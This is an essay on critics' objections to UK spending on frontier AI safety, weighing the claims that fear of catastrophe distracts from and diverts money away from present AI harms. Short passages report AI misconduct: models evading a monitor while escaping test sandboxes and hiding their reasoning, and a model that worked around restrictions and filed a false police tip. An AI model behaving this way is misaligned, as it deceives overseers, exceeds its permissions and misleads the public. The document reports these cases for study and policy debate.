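# AI ethics scholars' objections to large public spending on frontier AI safety

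## The public programmes and the people who object to them

Since 2023 governments have funded research into the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom was among the first, and its researchers now test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control. Scholars of AI ethics, who study how AI systems affect people and who profits from them, have objected to this spending almost from the start, and campaigners and some legislators have joined them. They complain that AI already harms people through biased decisions, badly paid labour and officials who cannot account for what their software did, and that governments have funded other work instead of addressing these harms.

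### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and present harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The boundary moves with each new release, and people dispute where it lies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the British programme, called the term contested in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) and took it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. Its definition could also include systems built for a single task if they could do great harm.

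Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Much of it is model evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves, usually before release and outside any particular use. Some of it is more basic. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) described government research into abilities that might let an AI system evade human control. He also pointed to the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people set for them.

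Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. In December 2025, published tests by the National Physical Laboratory revealed racial bias in the face-matching software behind the UK's national police database. At one low-threshold setting, the software wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The standard example of harm to workers is still Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in TIME that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and torture. Their labels were used to train a filter for ChatGPT, so the workers were harmed by work that made the product safer for everyone else.

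The accountability case comes from the British benefits system. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the Department for Work and Pensions had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in software that selects claims for fraud checks. The department released its analysis with the affected age groups and nationalities blacked out. It stressed that a human official makes the final decision, but claimants still could not find out whether the software had singled them out unfairly.

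The police and benefits systems are small, specialised tools, far from the frontier, so an institute that tested only the largest general-purpose models would not have encountered either.

### How the British programme grew

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that between 2016 and 2022 British legislators and regulators worried mainly about bias, opaque decisions and social media. In 2018 the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to promote responsible uses of AI. Catastrophic risk became a central policy concern only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

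In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. A foundation model is a system that learns from huge amounts of data and can then serve many purposes. The taskforce was modelled on the one that had secured Covid-19 vaccines, and safety was one of its several aims. Ministers meant the money for infrastructure and public-service procurement, and they wanted Britain to be competitive in the technology. They had already committed about £900 million to computing power. The first £100 million was much closer to industrial policy than its later reputation suggests. By November ministers were citing the same sum as proof that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country.

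In September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). The research team moved to the institute, while work on public-sector uses of AI and on national capability stayed in the department. DSIT gave the institute four early priorities for testing: misuse by criminals and hostile actors, effects on society including bias and discrimination, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. It promised to hold funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need.

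Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted a focus on serious risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the announcement (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*), he also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", although the government dropped bias from its remit. Kyle's list fits the usual division between future catastrophe and present harm poorly, because people already use AI to commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

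In its spending memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) planned £60 million for AISI in 2026–27, £9 million (13%) less than the year before and roughly 0.4% of the department's £14.1 billion research budget. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) put the total at £240 million within a four-year settlement, an average of £60 million a year. By the time of that report, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

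The cut did not last long. In October 2026 ministers announced a further £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement followed security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The Treasury set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

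### The case for public money

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor who chaired the taskforce, made the fullest early defence of the spending to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His argument started from what he called state capacity. He said that universities and public bodies already understood the science when Britain had to decide how to govern embryo research in the 1980s, whereas the leading AI researchers had left for private companies because only companies could pay for the computing power. Hogarth recalled finding only one machine-learning researcher in the department when he arrived.

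Hogarth argued that the public was therefore relying on companies "marking their own homework". OpenAI had published an account of its own safety tests when it released GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Hogarth thought the effort was sincere but the arrangement was untenable, given how powerful the technology was becoming. He expected it to keep getting more powerful quickly, because developers had increased the computing resources used for a given model by a factor of 100 million in ten years.

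Hogarth then explained why he started with national security. A model that writes software well can help with cyber-attacks, and one that is good at biology can make a biological attack easier. The people who know most about such attacks work for the state, often on secret material, and companies had been trying to judge the danger without them. To show that a security failure can affect patients, Hogarth reminded the peers of WannaCry, the malicious software that had disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts.

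He told them that most of the money would go on hiring. After 11 weeks he had ten experts, while private employers offered ten times the pay.

Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She noted that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry into embryo research, had been a philosopher. Hogarth asked for patience. He said that the board included a practising doctor, and that the taskforce was addressing the most urgent risks first while building up other work in parallel.

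Of his two arguments, only the one from national security gives a reason to prioritise catastrophic risks over present harms. The argument that companies should not mark their own homework applies as much to a firm selling recruitment software as to OpenAI. The national security argument depends on the danger being both serious and near, and many of the critics disagree with him about that.

Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that £100 million was "not a lot of money". The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, was spending about £7 billion a year. He also wondered why a programme about security was not in the Ministry of Defence.

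### Beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want much more spending on AI safety often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project had cost about $22 billion and Apollo about $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. US consumer prices have risen by a little over half since then. The table adjusts her figures for that rise and converts the British sums at the October 2026 exchange rate.

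| Programme | Period | Approximate cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, four-year settlement | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | $0.3 billion |
| AISI, with the extra £120 million | the same, if spent in those years | $0.5 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $34 billion |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $150 billion |

Estimates of Apollo's cost vary with the price index. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society put it at $257 billion in 2020 dollars. Even on the lower figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 70 times as much as AISI will over four years, and Apollo about 300 times as much. Each American programme took about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year. The same share of British output would be around £12 billion, or 200 times AISI's planned budget for 2026–27.

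Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has argued for spending on that scale. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he weighed the value people place on avoiding a small chance of death against the likely effectiveness of the spending. He concluded that spending at least 1% of national output a year could be justified under a wide range of assumptions, even without counting future generations. That figure covers all means of reducing the risk, and research would be only a part of it.

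No government has a safety programme close to this size, and the critics have mostly objected to far smaller efforts, such as a taskforce, a summit, or an institute with a budget in the tens of millions. Applying their objections to a megaproject is therefore an inference. Some objections would be stronger against a larger programme. A British programme costing £12 billion a year would nearly match DSIT's entire research budget, and it is hard to see how other research could be unaffected. Whether objections to who runs the work would still apply depends on how a government designed the larger programme.

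### The critics and their four claims

Three organisations recur in the dispute. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after her departure from Google, does independent research rooted in the communities AI affects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in London in 2018, studies how data and AI can work for people and society. The AI Now Institute in New York does policy research on AI, particularly on the power of the large technology companies.

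The critics differ in how far their objections go. The Ada Lovelace Institute has pressed for a broader programme backed by law, and DSIT named it in 2023 among the bodies whose work AISI's tests of social impact would build on. Gebru goes further. In *Timnit Gebru*, a July 2026 interview in Scientific American, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and wanted the incentives for research separated from corporations and the military. She was speaking about American science in general, but the principle is hard to reconcile with Britain's AISI, which relies on companies for access to their models and had the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ on its first advisory board.

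Between them the critics make four claims, which often arrive together and need different evidence.

One objection is that the catastrophes are too speculative to fund. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee took a similar view in 2018, judging the real risks of AI "far more mundane, yet still pressing". DSIT partly conceded the point in 2023, when the foreword to its founding paper called the existence of some risks "contentious and polarising" and promised to make the discussion more empirical. Defenders answer that uncertainty about a grave danger is a reason to investigate it, at least while investigation is cheap. The objection is also weaker now for some risks than for others, since security incidents with advanced models have happened, while permanent loss of human control remains a forecast.

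The distraction claim is that concern about AI catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. It is about what journalists, ministers and the public focus on, regardless of how money is spent. Lawrence gave the Lords an example of what critics fear. The government was putting £30 million into a research hub for responsible AI while it planned its safety summit, and he was baffled by how little notice existing investments of that kind received.

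The diversion claim is that funding catastrophic-risk research takes money away from work on present harms. It requires evidence of a trade-off, because both budgets could rise together, and cutting one would not necessarily increase the other.

Finally, critics hold that the programmes study the wrong thing and are controlled by the wrong people. Harding complained about a taskforce made up of AI researchers and security officials. Lawrence told the Lords there was "a very serious danger" of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or policy comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. AISI is vulnerable to this because it has no statutory powers and depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

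Critics draw two incompatible conclusions from these claims. Some would not fund the research at all, which follows most directly from the belief that the catastrophes are fantasy, or that public money for studying them mainly benefits the companies that make the models. Others would fund it differently, with tests of AI in actual use, researchers from more disciplines, and legal powers over developers. These critics can accept that catastrophic risks are real, and may even want the government to spend more.

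## Whether fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Both critics who want to end catastrophic-risk research and critics who want to widen it argue that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Their argument has three premises: AI already does harm that governments could reduce, the catastrophes are speculative, and people would otherwise give present harms the attention they give to catastrophe. Researchers have mostly tested the third premise, because surveys and counts of new laws can provide evidence about it. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the catastrophes are. If one were likely enough, moving some attention towards it would be sensible and not a distraction.

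### The critics' case since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its drafters cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter on 31 March. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

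Their objection was partly about blame. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and says regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

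Many people who signed the pause letter shared these worries. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 signatories and collected the views of 37 for *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Their concerns included misinformation, job losses, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. The sample is small and self-selected, and the findings give each side a little support. Fear of catastrophe had not displaced these experts' other concerns, but the public debate had largely attributed to them a fear that most of them did not hold.

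In October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, in a letter co-organised by the Trades Union Congress. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI while including large technology companies. They argued that AI was already harming many people, such as those fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

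Gebru told WIRED in September 2026 that when a bridge falls down, nobody asks whether it decided to collapse, and the responsibility stays with people. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026) summarises her view that stories of extinction can draw attention away from human accountability as well as from present harms. Three weeks later she told the American news programme Democracy Now! that technology executives market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports that she thinks they do so to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing law. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender had made a similar charge to the BBC in May, saying the companies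 would like people to overlook environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

People with quite different aims argue that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg did so in 2023, when he was a senior executive at Meta. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) "a distraction and harmful". It places Krishnan among the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and notes that AI ethics researchers favour regulation. Taking attention away from catastrophe would not necessarily move it to biased software or underpaid data workers, because some people who make the argument would be content for governments to regulate neither catastrophic risks nor present harms.

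### Harms that governments could reduce

Nobody in this debate seriously denies that present harms exist, and the British cases show that governments could reduce some of them. Raising the threshold for a match was a partial remedy for the bias in police face matching. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs did this in 2024 after learning of the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

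This supports the critics' premise that present harms are neglected, but weakens their explanation that fear of catastrophe is the cause. Police leaders knew about the harm and had a way to reduce it, but chose investigative leads instead. Fear of AI catastrophe played no visible part in that decision, or in the case of the benefits software, where officials had done the analysis but withheld the parts that mattered. Present harms can persist because somebody gains from the system that causes them, and would do so even if nobody feared superintelligence.

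### How speculative the catastrophes are

Gebru rejects the catastrophic scenarios outright. In a November podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that when she told journalists "magical machine gods don't exist," they asked how she knew. She thought the people predicting such a machine should have to provide evidence. She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could.

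The burden of proof is fairly placed, but the evidence for misuse differs from the evidence for loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate routes to disaster. Gebru's point about machine gods applies only to loss of control, because a terrorist could cause a disaster with an assistant that is capable but far from godlike.

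By late 2026, leading models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. These capabilities are hard to reconcile with the view that the technology is mainly marketing.

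However, Gebru's description, "faulty, unreliable", still fits. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that, in a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting guessed at 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A system can be both powerful and unreliable, and that combination is more worrying than either trait alone.

There is also some evidence about control. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things overseers read. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely), recent models more often evaded a monitor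 that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the result concerns their ability and gives little indication of what they would do unprompted. It is still a measurement, whereas there are only arguments and forecasts about human extinction.

The Lords committee that had questioned Hogarth and Lawrence took a middle position in 2024. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the members thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But they did not rule out catastrophe, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and there were no early-warning indicators.

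In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which they thought unhelpful. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is sound and justifies giving the subject some attention. But it does not settle how much, and a sufficiently terrible scenario can pass the test on very thin evidence. The critics' premise that the risk is speculative is therefore strong for extinction and permanent loss of control, but weak for serious misuse, because the abilities needed for it are already appearing.

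### Whether attention to one crowds out the other

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through an online panel, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

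One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

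The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could produce such a difference, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

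| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

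Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only statistically significant one shows slightly more concern about immediate harms. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Only the second study had British participants, so the effect could be specific to Britain, though this is not very likely. In the third study, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

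Some defenders of safety work have read too much into the experiments. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is right, because participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. Participants in the experiments also saw a handful of headlines only once, which is a poor imitation of three years of news. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the results count against the claim that fear of catastrophe distracts individuals, but they leave open how it affects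 political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of media in 27 countries, found that existential risks made up a small part of reporting on AI and that journalists wrote more about risks already affecting society. This makes it implausible that fear of catastrophe has crowded out press coverage of present harms on a large scale. The small share of coverage about existential risks could still have a large influence on ministers if that were what they read.

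In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked for signs that concern about catastrophe was drawing attention and resources away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, which came after months of public alarm about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Google searches for most AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The clearest negative effect was on searches for copyright, which extends far beyond AI. The Ford Foundation made new grants in August 2023 to DAIR and to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

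One item did support the critics, though Grunewald considered it weak evidence. Three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit concerned catastrophe, but an international meeting has reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Grunewald also admitted that unmeasured influences could distort the search analysis. The study as a whole covered only the months after the alarm began, too short a time for changes in research careers or departmental priorities to show.

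Neither investigation includes a case of a minister choosing between the two subjects, and neither can show what a government would have done with its time and money if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Showing that would require evidence from inside government, such as records of what officials dropped when the summit was announced, or a comparison of similar countries that reacted differently. When AISI lost its work on bias in 2025, ministers cited national security and crime, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with this apparent example of displacement.

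Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument to test it. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Most often, they find the causal link missing. Investment did rise sharply, for instance, but they attribute both the investment and the alarm to the release of ChatGPT. On legislation, they cite California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

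They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but grant that some trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing about existential risk, so a person worried only about extinction would not fund it. Their analysis usefully shows how many steps the argument needs, but it adds less evidence than it seems to, because much of its empirical material comes from Grunewald and the rest from a few American examples. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

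In TIME in August 2023, the AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued that AI was already doing harm and that the doomsday risks were also real. They said people did not have to choose between the two, because stronger oversight of AI companies would help with both. How far that is true depends on the measure. A duty to report incidents, or a right for outsiders to inspect a company's systems, could help both a claimant refused benefits and a biosecurity expert, but a test of whether a model can help make nerve gas does not help the claimant.

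### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. In most of those, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

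To a scholar of accountability, this incident is about the company's conduct. Anthropic connected Claude to the internet, did not notice for weeks that it had given false information to a murder inquiry, and told the police late. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what Claude wanted, because software has no more intentions than a bridge does. Familiar remedies, such as liability for the operator and a deadline for reporting, require no theory of machine minds.

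A safety researcher would want to know why the model did it. Nobody at Anthropic had intended the tip, so a rule against sending false tips would not have been enough. If small models take unintended actions on public websites, more capable ones with wider access could do much more damage. An operator needs to understand the behaviour to prevent it.

The bridge comparison is right that people are responsible, but it leaves room for studying how the system behaves. After a bridge collapses, investigators study how the steel failed, partly to decide whether the engineers should have known. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about the argument that AI is dangerous only through human failings. Any accident can be traced to a human failing if one looks back far enough. Someone still has to examine how the system behaves to identify which precaution was missing.

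In this case, attention to catastrophic risk seems to have helped with present harms. Anthropic was looking for unintended behaviour by its models, and its findings gave the Philadelphia police grounds to complain about the company's conduct.

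## Whether the money comes at the expense of work on present harms

The survey evidence on attention does not refute the claim that safety spending diverts money from present harms, because people can attend to two causes at once but a government cannot spend the same pound twice. The claim is still hard to prove, since that requires identifying a budget that would otherwise have gone to work on bias, labour or accountability. Showing that AISI has far more money than the equality regulator is not enough, because that gap could have arisen in several ways.

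If a minister cuts a fairness programme to fund AISI, the money does come at the expense of work on present harms. More often, the Treasury provides new money. The fairness programme then keeps its existing budget and loses only what it might have received, so a critic has to show what ministers would otherwise have done with the new money. Both budgets may also grow, perhaps because public alarm makes the Treasury more willing to fund anything that makes AI safer. In that case, catastrophic-risk research might even have helped the fairness programme.

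### Gebru's essay on private money

Gebru published her best-known complaint about money, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), in Wired five months before Britain announced its taskforce. Her target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members put preventing an AI apocalypse first. She wrote that "research priorities follow the funding" and listed billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing such an apocalypse, including Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

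The money Gebru cited was all private, and the largest sums were capital for companies. OpenAI's backers committed $1 billion in 2015, and Anthropic raised $704 million in 2021. In her only academic example, an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes sponsored by Bankman-Fried's charity. She said she had never seen such an amount in any academic discipline.

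Her argument also differs from the diversion claim. She held that money given in the name of safety had paid for harmful products, because OpenAI's GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger language models. On that account, the funders added to present harms as well as neglecting research on them. The charge has some force against a company that raises capital by promising safety and then sells models, but much less against AISI, which sells nothing and tests models that others have built.

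Her point about priorities does apply to public money. Researchers go where there are grants, jobs and prizes. With a little over 100 technical staff, AISI is probably too small to change the direction of a discipline, but a megaproject would compete with work on bias for the same computer scientists, and could attract many of them.

British critics' complaints have mostly not been about money. The campaigners who wrote to Sunak in 2023 objected to the summit's guest list and agenda. The people who did ask for money were MPs and regulators, and they measured the shortfall against the wealth of AI companies or against their own past budgets, not against AISI's budget.

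### What the regulators received

In February 2024 UK ministers announced £10 million to help regulators, in sectors from telecoms to education, understand AI and deal with its risks. *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government's announcement, also mentions the £100 million already invested in AISI.

The ratio leaves out some relevant spending. Ministers also announced £2 million for research on what responsible AI means in fields such as policing and education, £9 million for joint work with American researchers on trustworthy AI, and £19 million for 21 projects on responsible AI. Including all three raises the total to £40 million and lowers the ratio to 2.5 to one. This count is generous because the government wanted the £19 million to speed up the use of AI and raise productivity.

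The comparison looks worse for the regulators over a longer period. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the government offered the £10 million to "jumpstart" their abilities, whereas it had promised AISI yearly funding for the rest of the decade. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed AISI but called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". Shared equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for plans, it came to about £714,000 each, which the committee calculated was 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. AISI would spend the equivalent of one regulator's share in a little over four days under its planned budget for 2026–27.

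More money might help the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce the law against discrimination. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she equated to a 35% cut. Regulators told the same hearing that the Equality Act already largely covers discrimination by AI, but that they lack the capacity to enforce it and so mostly react to problems after the event (*Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

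Restoring the EHRC's budget to its 2012 value would cost about £9 million a year, or 15% of AISI's planned budget. The increase could pay for enforcement against the harms the critics describe.

But AISI did not cause the shortage. The EHRC's freeze had already lasted 11 years when the taskforce began, and the Commons committee blamed austerity for the regulators' wider difficulties. Closing AISI would not have ended the freeze either, because the two bodies answer to different departments and research money cannot simply be spent on a regulator's casework. DSIT said in 2023 that AISI's funding would come from a research and development budget that was about to reach £20 billion.

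If safety research took money from anything in 2023, it was most likely from industrial policy, which was part of the purpose of the £100 million when ministers first announced it.

Ministers could still have given the regulators more money, but they could have taken it from anything in the research budget, so critics need a reason to single out AISI. Their reason is that governments justify both AISI and the regulators as ways of protecting the public from AI, so it is fair to ask why AISI received so much more.

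Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, unintentionally strengthened the regulators' case. The minister recalled that Parliament's first laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan then praised AISI, but the story fits the EHRC at least as well, because it lacks the inspectors to enforce the law it already has.

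### How AISI came to drop bias

AISI's original plan would have put safety money into work on present harms. In 2023, DSIT proposed that AISI test for biased outputs, systemic discrimination, invasions of privacy and psychological effects. Some tests would take place after a model's release, using records of how people used it and reports of incidents. DSIT also suggested tools for finding bias in training data and a process for the public to report harm.

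Others in government described the remit similarly. Sunak said AISI would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, told MPs in November 2023 that bias and discrimination were "dimensions of safety" (UK Parliament transcript). Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI had invited applications for research grants on these subjects. One concern was that AI in transport or the emergency services might reinforce existing biases.

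In February 2025 the government announced that AISI would not focus on bias. Kyle told the Commons science committee that the department was addressing bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system does what it should) and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, the competition provided a little over £465,000. AISI's four-year settlement is about 500 times as large. The department had launched the competition in 2023, while bias was still part of AISI's remit, so it did not really replace AISI's work on bias.

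In a statement to both Houses, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities AISI's team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. His claim has some merit, because bias had been one item within one of four areas for testing, but it was part of the remit until he removed it.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as accepting that national security is "an essential duty of any government". He doubted that ministers still had a plan for the other harms they had promised to tackle. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".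 Neither man said that safety research had taken money from work on bias. Birtwistle is among the critics who would widen AISI's programme.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks in the name of security could get AI systems approved for military use before they were ready.

Most of the evidence suggests that work on bias lost priority to national security, economic growth and relations with Washington. Meyer linked the decision to Britain's refusal, in the same week, to sign an international declaration on AI that the United States had also rejected. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". *The AI Security era has begun*, published in Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to safety work, presented the new name as primarily an attempt to please Donald Trump.

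The government had already begun to talk less about ethics and more about growth. In February 2024, under the Conservatives, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit said its new name reflected its role in supporting a mission to "sustain economic growth", according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024). This was a year before AISI changed its name, and before Trump returned to office.

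In the United States, the same political turn also threatened research on catastrophic risk. After reports of firings at the American safety institute, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, warned against "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe" (Fortune, 2025). The group's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the British decision, too, was a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

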